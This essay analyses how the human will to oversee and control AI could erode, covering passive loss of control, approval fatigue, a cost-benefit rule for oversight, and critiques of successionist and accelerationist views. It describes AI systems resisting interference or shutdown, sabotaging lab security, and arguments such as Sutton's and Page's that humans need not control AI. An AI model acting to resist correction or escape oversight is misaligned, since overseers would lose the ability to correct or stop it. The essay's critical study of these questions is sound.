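# Erosion of the human will to keep AI aligned and under control

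## Having the means to control AI and wanting to use them

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to oversee it and to adjust or stop it when it acts in unwanted ways. People can fail to control an AI system because they lack the tools, because the system outwits them, or because they have stopped trying. Most AI safety research addresses the first two causes by building monitors, testing models for deception, and looking for training methods that give AI systems the goals their makers want.

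People who could control AI might stop wanting to, stop thinking it necessary, or stop paying for it. This is an erosion of the will to control unless it comes from good reasons or a considered decision. Several pressures could cause it. Some people believe that AI ought to succeed humanity, or that nobody should slow it down. Others worry that control harms the AI systems themselves, if those systems have interests that count morally. Users grow attached to chatbots and resent changes to them. Companies dislike the cost of safeguards. A long run without accidents can make everyone less watchful. All of this could happen without an AI system deceiving or overpowering anyone. Better technical safeguards would help with the cost, but would probably do little about the other pressures.

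### Control, alignment and oversight

The definition of control above follows the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio surveyed the science. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines control more loosely as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

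Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Those people may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, so a system can be aligned with its maker but misaligned with the public. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment is sufficient for control, because a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might still hold a misaligned system in check. Control therefore matters most when nobody is sure about alignment. A company that trusts its alignment work has less reason to pay for control, and if that trust is misplaced, it has given up the safeguards that might have contained a misaligned system.

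Oversight means people watching, checking and correcting an AI system, with or without tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding as forms of oversight. The best-known arrangement is the "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves a system's actions before it carries them out. The European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a primary means of reducing risk.

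*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writing about loss of control rarely defines control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society could command every AI system it runs and still lose control of its food supply, or keep the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The narrower definition suits this report better, since its subject is the will to oversee and halt AI systems. But two of the paper's points still apply. Control always belongs to somebody, at some level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. An entity can also lose control simply by giving up when a goal fails.

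### Capacity and will

The capacity to control AI is the technical means, skills and legal powers needed to do so. The will to control AI is the readiness of those who have that capacity to use it and to accept the sacrifices involved.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to handle its purchasing. The firm has the capacity to control the agent because it has a log of every action, an engineer who can read the log, and a switch that stops the agent. One day the log shows odd payments, but the manager leaves the agent running because a halt would delay orders. Control has failed even though the firm had the capacity for it. A rival firm has the opposite problem if its managers are worried about their agent but have no logs to show them what it does.

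In practice, the means to control AI and the will to use them depend on each other. People won't pay for monitors or train engineers unless they want control, and unused skills fade. Some strategists already treat willingness as a scarce input in its own right. For example, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI by the political will behind them.

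### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them effectively. The decisions may be so opaque, complex or fast that people can't check them meaningfully or have little incentive to. People may also stop checking because they strongly trust the systems and nothing requires them to check. Competition makes this worse, since a company or government in a race may delegate more than it would otherwise choose to.

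Passive loss of control can mean a loss of capacity, when decisions come too fast for anyone to follow, or a loss of will, when people could follow the decisions but have stopped bothering. Erosion concerns the second sense, so from here on "passive loss of control" means loss that happens because people stop exercising oversight.

Later work has tended to treat passive loss of control as a side issue. In a footnote, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and says that passive ones are partly covered in a chapter on human autonomy. That chapter discusses fading skills, emotional dependence and automation bias (the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny). The report's glossary describes passive loss of control in terms of over-reliance on AI. That description fits a trusting user well, but it does not obviously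 fit a company that trusts its system very little and skips the checks because they cost money.

The 2026 chapter on active loss covers motives more fully. It mentions people who think less human control would be desirable, people whose attachment to AI systems might lead them to try to remove restrictions on ethical grounds, and deployers under pressure to spend less on safeguards. It also notes significant uncertainty about how common motives for deliberately undermining control are.

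In their literature survey in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a broader sense of passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for a variety of reasons. They also distinguish intentional from unintentional loss, and sudden from slow loss, which includes gradual disempowerment, a decline in human influence as society comes to depend on AI. One definition they collect, from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition covers only lost ability, so it would not apply to a developer that kept a working off-switch but never intended to use it.

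Uuk and colleagues go further and leave out passive loss altogether. They graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They considered only unintended, active loss because a system that resists correction is the hardest to recover from. That reason is sensible, but their verdict does not address whether people will keep overseeing systems that do not resist.

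Erosion is a cause, and passive loss is one of its possible results. Erosion can also make active loss easier. In an essay on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AI systems can misbehave more effectively when people have already handed them power. For example, an AI system can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it already does most of the security work. He imagines a spectrum. At one end, an AI with almost no power breaks out of a locked-down test environment. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies with everyone's consent, and only then turn against their overseers. The more the will to control AI has eroded, the closer a society is to that second end, and the less capable an AI system needs to be to do damage.

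### Whose will matters

Many people share the decision whether to control AI. Leaders of the companies that develop it decide how much time and computing power safety work gets, and whether a worrying test result delays a release. Their staff build the monitors and can object when managers ignore the monitors' warnings. Businesses that deploy AI agents choose what the agents may do without asking, and users approve or refuse individual actions. Voters and legislators decide whether the law requires any of this, and courts interpret the legal duties and decide who is liable for harm.

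Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share responsibility for oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Chatbots tell people to double-check important information, yet people have almost no effective means of doing so. If they are right, much of the daily work of oversight is left to the people who have the least say over how a system works and often the least reason to care about risks to others.

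The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes the lack of any requirement to exercise oversight among the conditions for passive loss of control. Legislators can create such a requirement, and a legal duty can substitute for flagging personal motivation, at least to the extent that officials enforce it. But it can more easily make people be present than make them pay attention.

Keeping control of AI takes continued effort from many people, but a single person might be able to give it up. According to the same report, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to cede control to it by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later requests. Society could lose control this way even if nearly everyone wanted to keep it, so the average level of will, as measured by an opinion poll, is a poor guide to safety.

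### When oversight seems worth its cost

A simple rule helps to show how different pressures could lead to the same result. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works cited here. A decider keeps oversight while

p × e × L > c

Here p is the decider's estimate of the chance of serious harm without oversight, and e is the share of that harm that oversight would prevent. L is the size of the loss as the decider values it, and c is the cost of oversight in the same unit. The left-hand side is the expected benefit of oversight.

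If p is 2%, e is 0.5, L is 1,000 and c is 5, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. This is more than c, so the decider keeps oversight. A large enough fall in p, e or L, or a large enough rise in c, would reverse the decision.

| What changes | p | e | L | c | Benefit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | kept |
| Harm seems less likely | 0.8% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | dropped |
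| Oversight seems less effective | 2% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | dropped |
| The loss seems smaller | 2% | 0.5 | 400 | 5 | 4 | dropped |
| Oversight costs more | 2% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 12 | 10 | dropped |

With these starting values, halving p to 1%, e to 0.25 or L to 500, or doubling the cost c to 10, is enough to reach break-even.

The AI system is the same in every row. If the true chance of harm stays at 2% but the decider comes to believe it is 0.8%, the decider drops oversight even though the danger hasn't changed. If good evidence shows that the chance has fallen to 0.8%, dropping oversight is the right decision and doesn't count as erosion. The rule gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only the decider's belief.

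The five pressures act on different terms:

- Successionist and accelerationist beliefs lower L for people who would not count the replacement of humanity as a great loss, and lower e for people who think nobody can hold AI back.
- Concern for AI welfare and rights raises c, since harm to the AI system joins the costs of altering or stopping it.
- Emotional attachment also raises c, because the user suffers when the system changes or disappears.
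- Commercial reluctance works through c as well: a safeguard that delays a product costs more when competitors do not wait.
- Complacency lowers p, as each uneventful year makes harm seem less likely.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) present a formal model related to this rule, designed with passive loss of control in mind. At each step an AI agent proposes an action and chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask", while a human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The proposed action goes through unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human may substitute another action or shut the system down. Both sides share a reward that is reduced by safety violations, and also by asking and overseeing. They prove that some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and that neither side can gain by moving away from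 it while staying safe. Under a further mild condition, a large enough penalty for violations leads to the same solution.

In one simulation, the agent's original route ran through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and, when it intervened, picked at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and safety violations fell to zero. This suggests that an overseer who doesn't understand the task can still help by paying attention at the right moments.

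The penalty plays much the same role as L. But the designer fixes the penalty, whereas erosion happens when the people responsible start to care less about it or to resent the charge. In the more realistic test, on tasks with software tools, a language model played the human, so the result concerns how to divide oversight, not whether people will keep doing it. The game also gives the human no power when the agent decides not to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this deliberately, to model settings where forcing an intervention would be too burdensome, and in those settings the human's willingness to oversee is not enough.

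A more serious limit of the simple rule is that people seldom calculate like this. They follow habits, rules and the example of colleagues, and some regard oversight as a duty that they would not give up for any amount of money. Even so, behaviour can change in the direction the rule implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. Under the rule, extra effort makes oversight less worthwhile, and a favourable attitude plausibly goes with a lower estimate of p. However, the stakes were tiny, and a government deciding about a dangerous system may not behave like someone labelling data.

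The other serious limit is that many deciders share the choice, and their L and c differ. If a company would bear only a tenth of the loss in the example, its own benefit from oversight is 1 against a cost of 5, so it drops oversight that would be worth 10 to everyone together. Nobody's will has declined. The company never had the will to keep oversight because most of the loss would fall on others, and only a law, a court or an insurer could make the company bear that loss.

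### Three hard cases

A doctor who reads scans with AI assistance for long enough may lose the ability to find tumours reliably by herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study with a modest effect, but it is consistent with an older worry. Mitchell and colleagues trace that worry to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness fade, leaving them least prepared when they have to step in.

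The doctor still wants to check, so she has lost capacity rather than will. Her hospital may have lost some of the will. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. A hospital that knows its doctors are losing the skill and will not pay for practice has made a choice about control, even if nobody there would describe it that way. The loss of skill can then weaken the will to keep checking. Once the doctor's checks catch only a fifth of the harm, e is 0.2, and under the rule her employer would stop paying for them. Stopping at that point is reasonable given the numbers, so if the will eroded, it did so earlier, when the hospital could still have preserved her skill.

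An overseer who approves everything unread is harder to classify. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users click through an agent's requests so often that they stop paying close attention to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the same problem at scale, when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can be present long before any failure reveals it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers in armed conflict who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target.

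In these cases people approve without reading, and a regulator who only counted approvals would find nothing missing. Whether they lack the will or the capacity to oversee depends on why they don't read. *Signals in the Noise* lists three causes: people move too fast, they have no access to the underlying data, or their institution rewards speed over verification. Someone with no access to the data lacks capacity, and so does someone facing a queue that no human could get through. An institution that rewards speed lacks will, and this is a failing of the managers who set the targets more than of the reviewer. Shortening the queue and giving reviewers access to the data would show whether they had the will, because those who had it would go back to reviewing carefully and the rest would keep approving without reading.

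Carlsmith reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems take or keep power in ways their users and designers did not intend. By this definition, a public does not lose control if it debates for years and then votes to hand an AI system some power, such as setting interest rates, provided that nobody manipulated or coerced the voters. People might hand over power because it is useful to them, or because they come to think that AI systems deserve a share in political life. Carlsmith accepts that the result could still be bad, but thinks that debate about alignment has focused too much on that possibility.

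If the vote was a considered decision, it is not erosion either, though a long debate is only partial evidence that it was. Voters may have argued for years from an estimate of danger that had drifted down for no good reason, so telling a justified change of mind from drift requires examining the reasons as well as the procedure. It also matters a lot whether the public can take the power back. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control. If a later parliament can revoke the grant, and enough officials still know how to set interest rates, the public has delegated a task and kept control of it. If the grant is permanent, the public has chosen to give up control of that power. But a revocable grant relies on later generations who never took part in the debate. They would have to keep officials trained for a job the AI system does every day, and be ready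 to use a power of revocation they have never seen used.

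## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. People who hold it may be fully able to control an AI system and still see little reason to keep doing so, because they think the loss that control guards against is small (L in the rule p × e × L > c).

The word "replace" covers several futures. Humans might live on in comfort while AI systems make the important decisions, or dwindle over many generations, or die in a catastrophe. Some successionists also count heavily modified humans among the successors. Successionists are often vague about which future they have in mind, which makes their view easier to defend than it should be.

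### Four positions under one name

Some people think it is desirable for AI to succeed humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the story from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. The story rests on Tegmark's memory of the party, so it is weak evidence of Page's current views.

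Others would accept succession without wishing for it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told the Journal that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction "would be OK". He did not claim that humans are holding the universe back.

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and market researcher, thinks AI should succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", and he wants developers to aim for one. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place.

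The mildest position is that a wiser humanity might choose succession later, and even some opponents of succession accept this. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous but allows that some future version of humanity may want a handover. He thinks people are still far from how wise they could become, individually and collectively, and should work on that first. One reader replied that this concedes too much, since a future humanity "might want" anything. That objection is fair against anyone who treats the possibility as a reason to act now, but it is weaker against leaving the choice to people who will know more.

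| Position | When a handover would be right | What follows for control today |
|---|---|---|
| Succession is desirable | As soon as AI can take over | Control only causes delay |
| Succession is acceptable | Whenever it happens, if the result is good enough | Control is optional |
| Only a worthy successor should take over | Once an AI meets the standard | Keep control until someone can show that an AI meets it |
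| A wiser humanity might choose it | After people have become wiser and decided | Keep control, so that the choice stays open |

Only the views in the top two rows give anyone a reason to relax control now. Kulveit complains that successionists often argue that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then act as if they had established the much stronger claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good.

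### The case as its holders make it

People who hold this view most often describe AI as family. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, is less alarmed than many people about future machines because he sees them as "our progeny", or "mind children". In this picture, humanity continues in a stronger form through the machines that take over.

Sutton also uses the comparison of AI to children to question whether people should be able to control AI or turn it off. He asked the Journal whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who does the wrong thing, and objected that most discussion of AI assumes people want to be able to control it.

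In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton placed this view in a history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He described humans, animals and plants as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He argued that people do understand the AI systems they design, and that those systems will be able to design others. He thinks humans should be proud of starting this transition. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes things as they are.

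Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to augmented humans, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

If all four steps hold, succession will come, but it could still be terrible. Sutton accepts that both good and bad outcomes are possible.

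Faggella bases his case on the value of consciousness. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he called consciousness a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity a torch that currently carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and forms of value that humans can't imagine, shouldn't we let it?

Parents can safely let go because children inherit a human nature and grow up among people, so most turn out tolerably decent even when their parents make mistakes. The appealing comparison between AI and children leaves this out, and nobody has a comparable assurance about AI. Parents also don't expect their child to displace everyone else's children, whereas a few companies could create successors for the whole species.

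Patel told Sutton that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though the Nazis were human too. He compared Sutton's openness to change to that of a Russian in the last years of the tsars, who would have been wise to ask what kind of change was coming. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel thought not, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton largely agreed and added that change should be voluntary.

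That last condition would be hard to meet. If succession had to be voluntary, its supporters would need the consent of a great many people who currently do not want it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Value does not depend on biology.
2. AI could have more of what matters than humans do.
3. Preferring humans because they are human is a bias.
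4. So human control of AI should end at some point.

There is a good case for the claim about biology. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it should be just as bad in a body made of silicon. But a person can accept this without knowing whether a particular AI feels anything. *Unpicking Extinction* cites a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an "uninhabited society" that is technologically advanced and builds complex structures but contains no conscious being and nobody whose welfare matters. It might look like a magnificent successor from the outside, but if humanity handed over to it, nobody would be left to benefit or to notice the mistake. It is far from settled which AI systems, if any, have moral status, and a handover would risk everything on the successors having it.

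The second premise needs some measure of "what matters", and successionists disagree about the measure. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a critical commentary, contrasts total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings, with effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and value intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. Bostrom's uninhabited society could score very highly on the accelerationists' measure and zero on the utilitarians'. Successionists could therefore disagree about whether the same future is a triumph or a catastrophe, and a developer cannot work out what to build from the general claim that AI could have "more".

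The utilitarian version is the more developed of the two. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, discusses "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. The idea updates an old objection to utilitarianism, the "utility monster", which gets so much pleasure from resources that, under utilitarianism, it ought to receive all of them. Most people take the monster to show that something is wrong with the theory.

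Even a committed utilitarian, though, has only a weak reason to remove humans. Suppose AI systems produce a units of wellbeing from each unit of resources and humans produce h, where a is larger than h and both are positive. If humans keep a share s of the resources, total wellbeing per unit is

(1 − s) × a + s × h

If all resources would produce value a when used by AI and h when used by humans, giving humans a share s loses s × (a − h) compared with giving AI everything. That is less than s × a. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, so the loss from keeping humanity is less than one ten-thousandth of the maximum value. If the resources are those of the reachable universe, 0.01% is also far more than humans have now.

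AI Frontiers objects that the compromise still puts AI interests ahead of human ones. Nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans their small share, so utilitarians may have to choose between securing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous amount of AI wellbeing. AI Frontiers expects many of them to risk human survival for that chance. The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how people would act under uncertainty, and the commentary acknowledges that perhaps none of the utilitarian-leaning people it discusses would endorse human extinction.

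Successionists argue that favouring humans over digital minds may be a bias like racism, which has led people to deny others moral concern on irrelevant grounds. According to Vox, Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for resisting a digital takeover. The best reply is that partiality is not always prejudice. Most people think a parent may feed her own child before a stranger's. AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory that weights a person's concern for others by how closely they are connected to that person. Under this theory, people could give AI systems some moral consideration without letting them take over.

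A successionist can answer that racists also appealed to closeness, which is why partiality needs limits. It may justify keeping my house when a more deserving stranger would enjoy it more, but not torturing the stranger. Likewise, it could justify refusing to hand over the world to AI systems, but not cruelty to those that can suffer. Even strict impartiality wouldn't be enough to justify succession, because an impartial judge still has to count the interests of everyone alive today, and most people, as Kulveit points out, want their children to inherit the future.

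The charge of bias is also hard to reconcile with favouring AI systems as our "mind children". If favouring humans because they are ours is a prejudice, so is favouring AI systems because we made them.

A Vox article gives a different humanist reply, that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. But it also says successionists have spotted a real gap, since "human" has never been a fixed category and a humanism that only defends people as they are now offers little guidance on which changes to welcome. I don't think this helps the case for AI succession much, because a species can change itself a great deal without handing over to something else.

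The remaining conclusion is that human control of AI should end at some point. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument would still need to know when it should end, which AI should take over and who has the authority to decide. The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, whom AI Frontiers cites, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. But humans would first have to recognise such an AI, and an AI's ability to convince people that it deserves to rule wouldn't show that it does. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, and notes that some chatbot personas already persuade users to campaign for AI rights.

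Handing control to the wrong AI is also a worse mistake than keeping control of one that deserved to take over, because people probably couldn't undo it. If they wrongly keep control, they lose whatever the AI would have done better in the meantime, but they can still change their minds. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Bostrom gives a similar reason for avoiding extinction any time soon: while so many questions about what people want remain open, survival preserves "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later.

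### A worthy successor would have to be aimed at

Vox reports that many successionists think it is wrong to keep AI systems down, or even to align them with human values. But the first two premises don't support giving up on alignment. Whether the people responsible for an AI system want an obedient assistant or a conscious, kind and curious being that will one day run its own affairs, they need methods that reliably produce the AI they intend.

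If anything, a successionist needs those methods more than someone building an assistant does, because the maker of a flawed successor has given up the power to correct it or switch it off.

A reader commenting on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, an essay whose author doubts that AI values would be worse than human ones, argues that even if an AI takeover might be good, it still matters how people build and train the systems. The reader says that some character traits, and some arrangements for forming peaceful coalitions, look better than others across many possible futures, and asks whether it would make sense to pause and study this before going on.

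The rule for when oversight seems worth its cost can show how much the belief changes. Take the same invented figures as before, with p at 2%, e at 0.5 and c at 5. Suppose a successionist counts a takeover by a worthless AI as a loss of 1,000 and a takeover by a worthy one as no loss at all. If w is the chance that an AI which escaped control would be worthy, the expected benefit of oversight is

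0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 × (1 − w) = 10 × (1 − w)

With w at 10%, the benefit is 9, so the successionist should keep oversight. The benefit falls below the cost only when w rises above 50%. Someone who believes digital minds are valuable therefore has reason to drop control only if they are also confident that a good successor will appear without much effort to produce one. Some seem to believe this. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, describes it as "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems.

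### How many people hold the view

The most detailed reporting is Vox's account of Faggella's symposium, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US AI policy. The organisers let Vox's reporter attend on condition that the article named only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans did not survive, because AI systems learned from human text and would carry on the human spirit. A biologist preferred a merger of humans and AI, and expected only a select group of people to make it through.

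The event supports a weaker claim than Vox's conclusion that the view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. People go to symposiums out of curiosity, and at least one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If that is right, the view is rare elsewhere.

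Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, has a similar impression. Landymore reports that Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but he gives no count of these people.

The claim that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction, which often comes up in online debates, seems to go back to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers, he separately estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would embrace extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch has also estimated that more than 1% of AI developers,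 and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals.

Critch's hundreds of conversations are useful evidence, especially on a subject that people avoid in public, but they are not a representative sample. He works on AI risk, so he probably meets an unusual mix of developers, and he may find it hard to tell a settled conviction from a remark made to provoke him. The 5% and the 10% may also overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. The evidence suggests that successionists are a minority of AI developers, probably a small one, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of several.

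No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI developers whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. Surveys have asked researchers how likely they think extinction is, but not whether they would welcome it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an academic paper that calls accelerationist sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders. The phrase is not a numerical estimate, and many people who want AI to advance quickly expect humans to benefit.

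Any survey would struggle to get candid answers. AI Frontiers describes an xAI employee who posted such opinions online and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there, citing posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Others may have learned to keep quiet. AI Frontiers also argues that utilitarians pose the larger threat, and supports this partly by listing marriages, a shared house and other ties between AI company staff and the effective altruism movement. Such personal ties are poor evidence that anyone wants AI to replace humanity.

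A small minority could still matter. In a company of 3,000 people, 1% is 30, and some of them may build or run the safeguards. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, but insiders release an AI anyway because they think the vote would sacrifice too much future wellbeing. A less dramatic case seems to me more likely to go unnoticed, such as a manager who doesn't much mind whether humans stay in charge and so doesn't object when a colleague proposes cutting a test.

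### Why the view might spread

Kulveit asks why people might adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. Most people who advance AI know the basic argument that it is dangerous because humans may not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own. They speed up the work anyway but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable.

Other tensions add to it. People grieve in advance for the loss of a world in which their skills matter, and they dread extinction. They also want to be on the winning side of history. Warnings about AI conflict with a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

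Kulveit draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Contradictory beliefs produce contradictory predictions, so an idea that reconciles them brings relief. People constantly recombine old ideas and pass some on, and Kulveit expects those that bring relief to spread whether or not they are true. Successionism brings a good deal of relief because it lets people see the developer as a hero, the future as good, and the loss of humanity as a stage in progress. It builds on existing guilt over the treatment of animals and the environment, on the history of widening moral concern, and on the belief that progress has a direction. AI personas may also help spread such ideas.

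He thinks fewer developers justify their work with successionism than by telling themselves that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, or that the risk is not that high.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as very capable AI approaches. The guest list in New York is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that people who already admire digital minds choose to work on them. A better test would be to track the same people's views before and after they join an AI company. One reader also doubted Kulveit's premise, suggesting that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes.

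Another reader objected that the account explains away sincere reasoning. Some people think hard about consciousness, ethics and the long-term future and end up as successionists. A critic who can dismiss their conclusion as a way to relieve discomfort could dismiss almost any belief the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that part of the appeal of worrying about AI risk is feeling that one has a secret, important insight. Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought one could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments.

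Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. Many, such as the rule about stopping at red lights, spread because they are useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, so its spread needs another explanation. He doubts that it spreads because the arguments for it are good. Ethics and the far future are so hard to reason about that people can find profound-sounding grounds for almost any position, and he says almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. He conceded to Ngo that he should have used several ideologies as examples, and agreed that the beliefs around AI risk are a somewhat strange case too.

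The reply is persuasive only to someone who already finds the arguments for succession weak. Kulveit's account therefore can't count as independent evidence that successionism is false, and the premises of those arguments have to be judged on their merits. The account is more relevant to erosion, because whether a decline in someone's will to control AI counts as erosion depends on why it happened. The account doesn't fit well with a utilitarian who reached the view in a philosophy seminar years before working on AI. It fits much better with an engineer who found the view untenable, joined an AI company, and then came to accept it without meeting any new argument.

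## Accelerationism and the claim that AI cannot be held back

Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no restraints. It overlaps with successionism, and Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes three well-known accelerationist texts as raw material for successionist beliefs. But many accelerationists want AI to go on serving people, and favour speed because they think restraint leads to deaths and lost wealth. A successionist who wants a worthy successor, by contrast, may prefer to go slowly.

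The three texts give different reasons for developing AI quickly. One appeals to physics, another to the benefits of AI, and the third to the claim that nobody can stop it. Someone could reject any two of these arguments and still accept the other.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, often shortened to e/acc, is a movement that grew up online in 2022. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out its reasoning. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, the movement's founder. They start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England: matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy from its surroundings and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Their argument runs:

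1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all arrangements of this kind. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and markets steer resources to the organisations that use them best.
3. These systems adapt best when they contain a lot of variety, and regulation reduces variety.
4. So people should leave the process free to run, and help it go faster.

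Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A physical tendency makes some outcomes more likely, but that is no reason to think them good. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter on a human timescale.

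An accelerationist could reply that more intelligence and more energy use are good in themselves, and many may believe this. But then the argument no longer rests on physics, and Bostrom's uninhabited society, which has no conscious beings, would count as a success. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry, arguing that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They offer little support for this beyond suggesting that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes complex enough. If an unconscious system could capture energy more efficiently, the process they describe would favour it.

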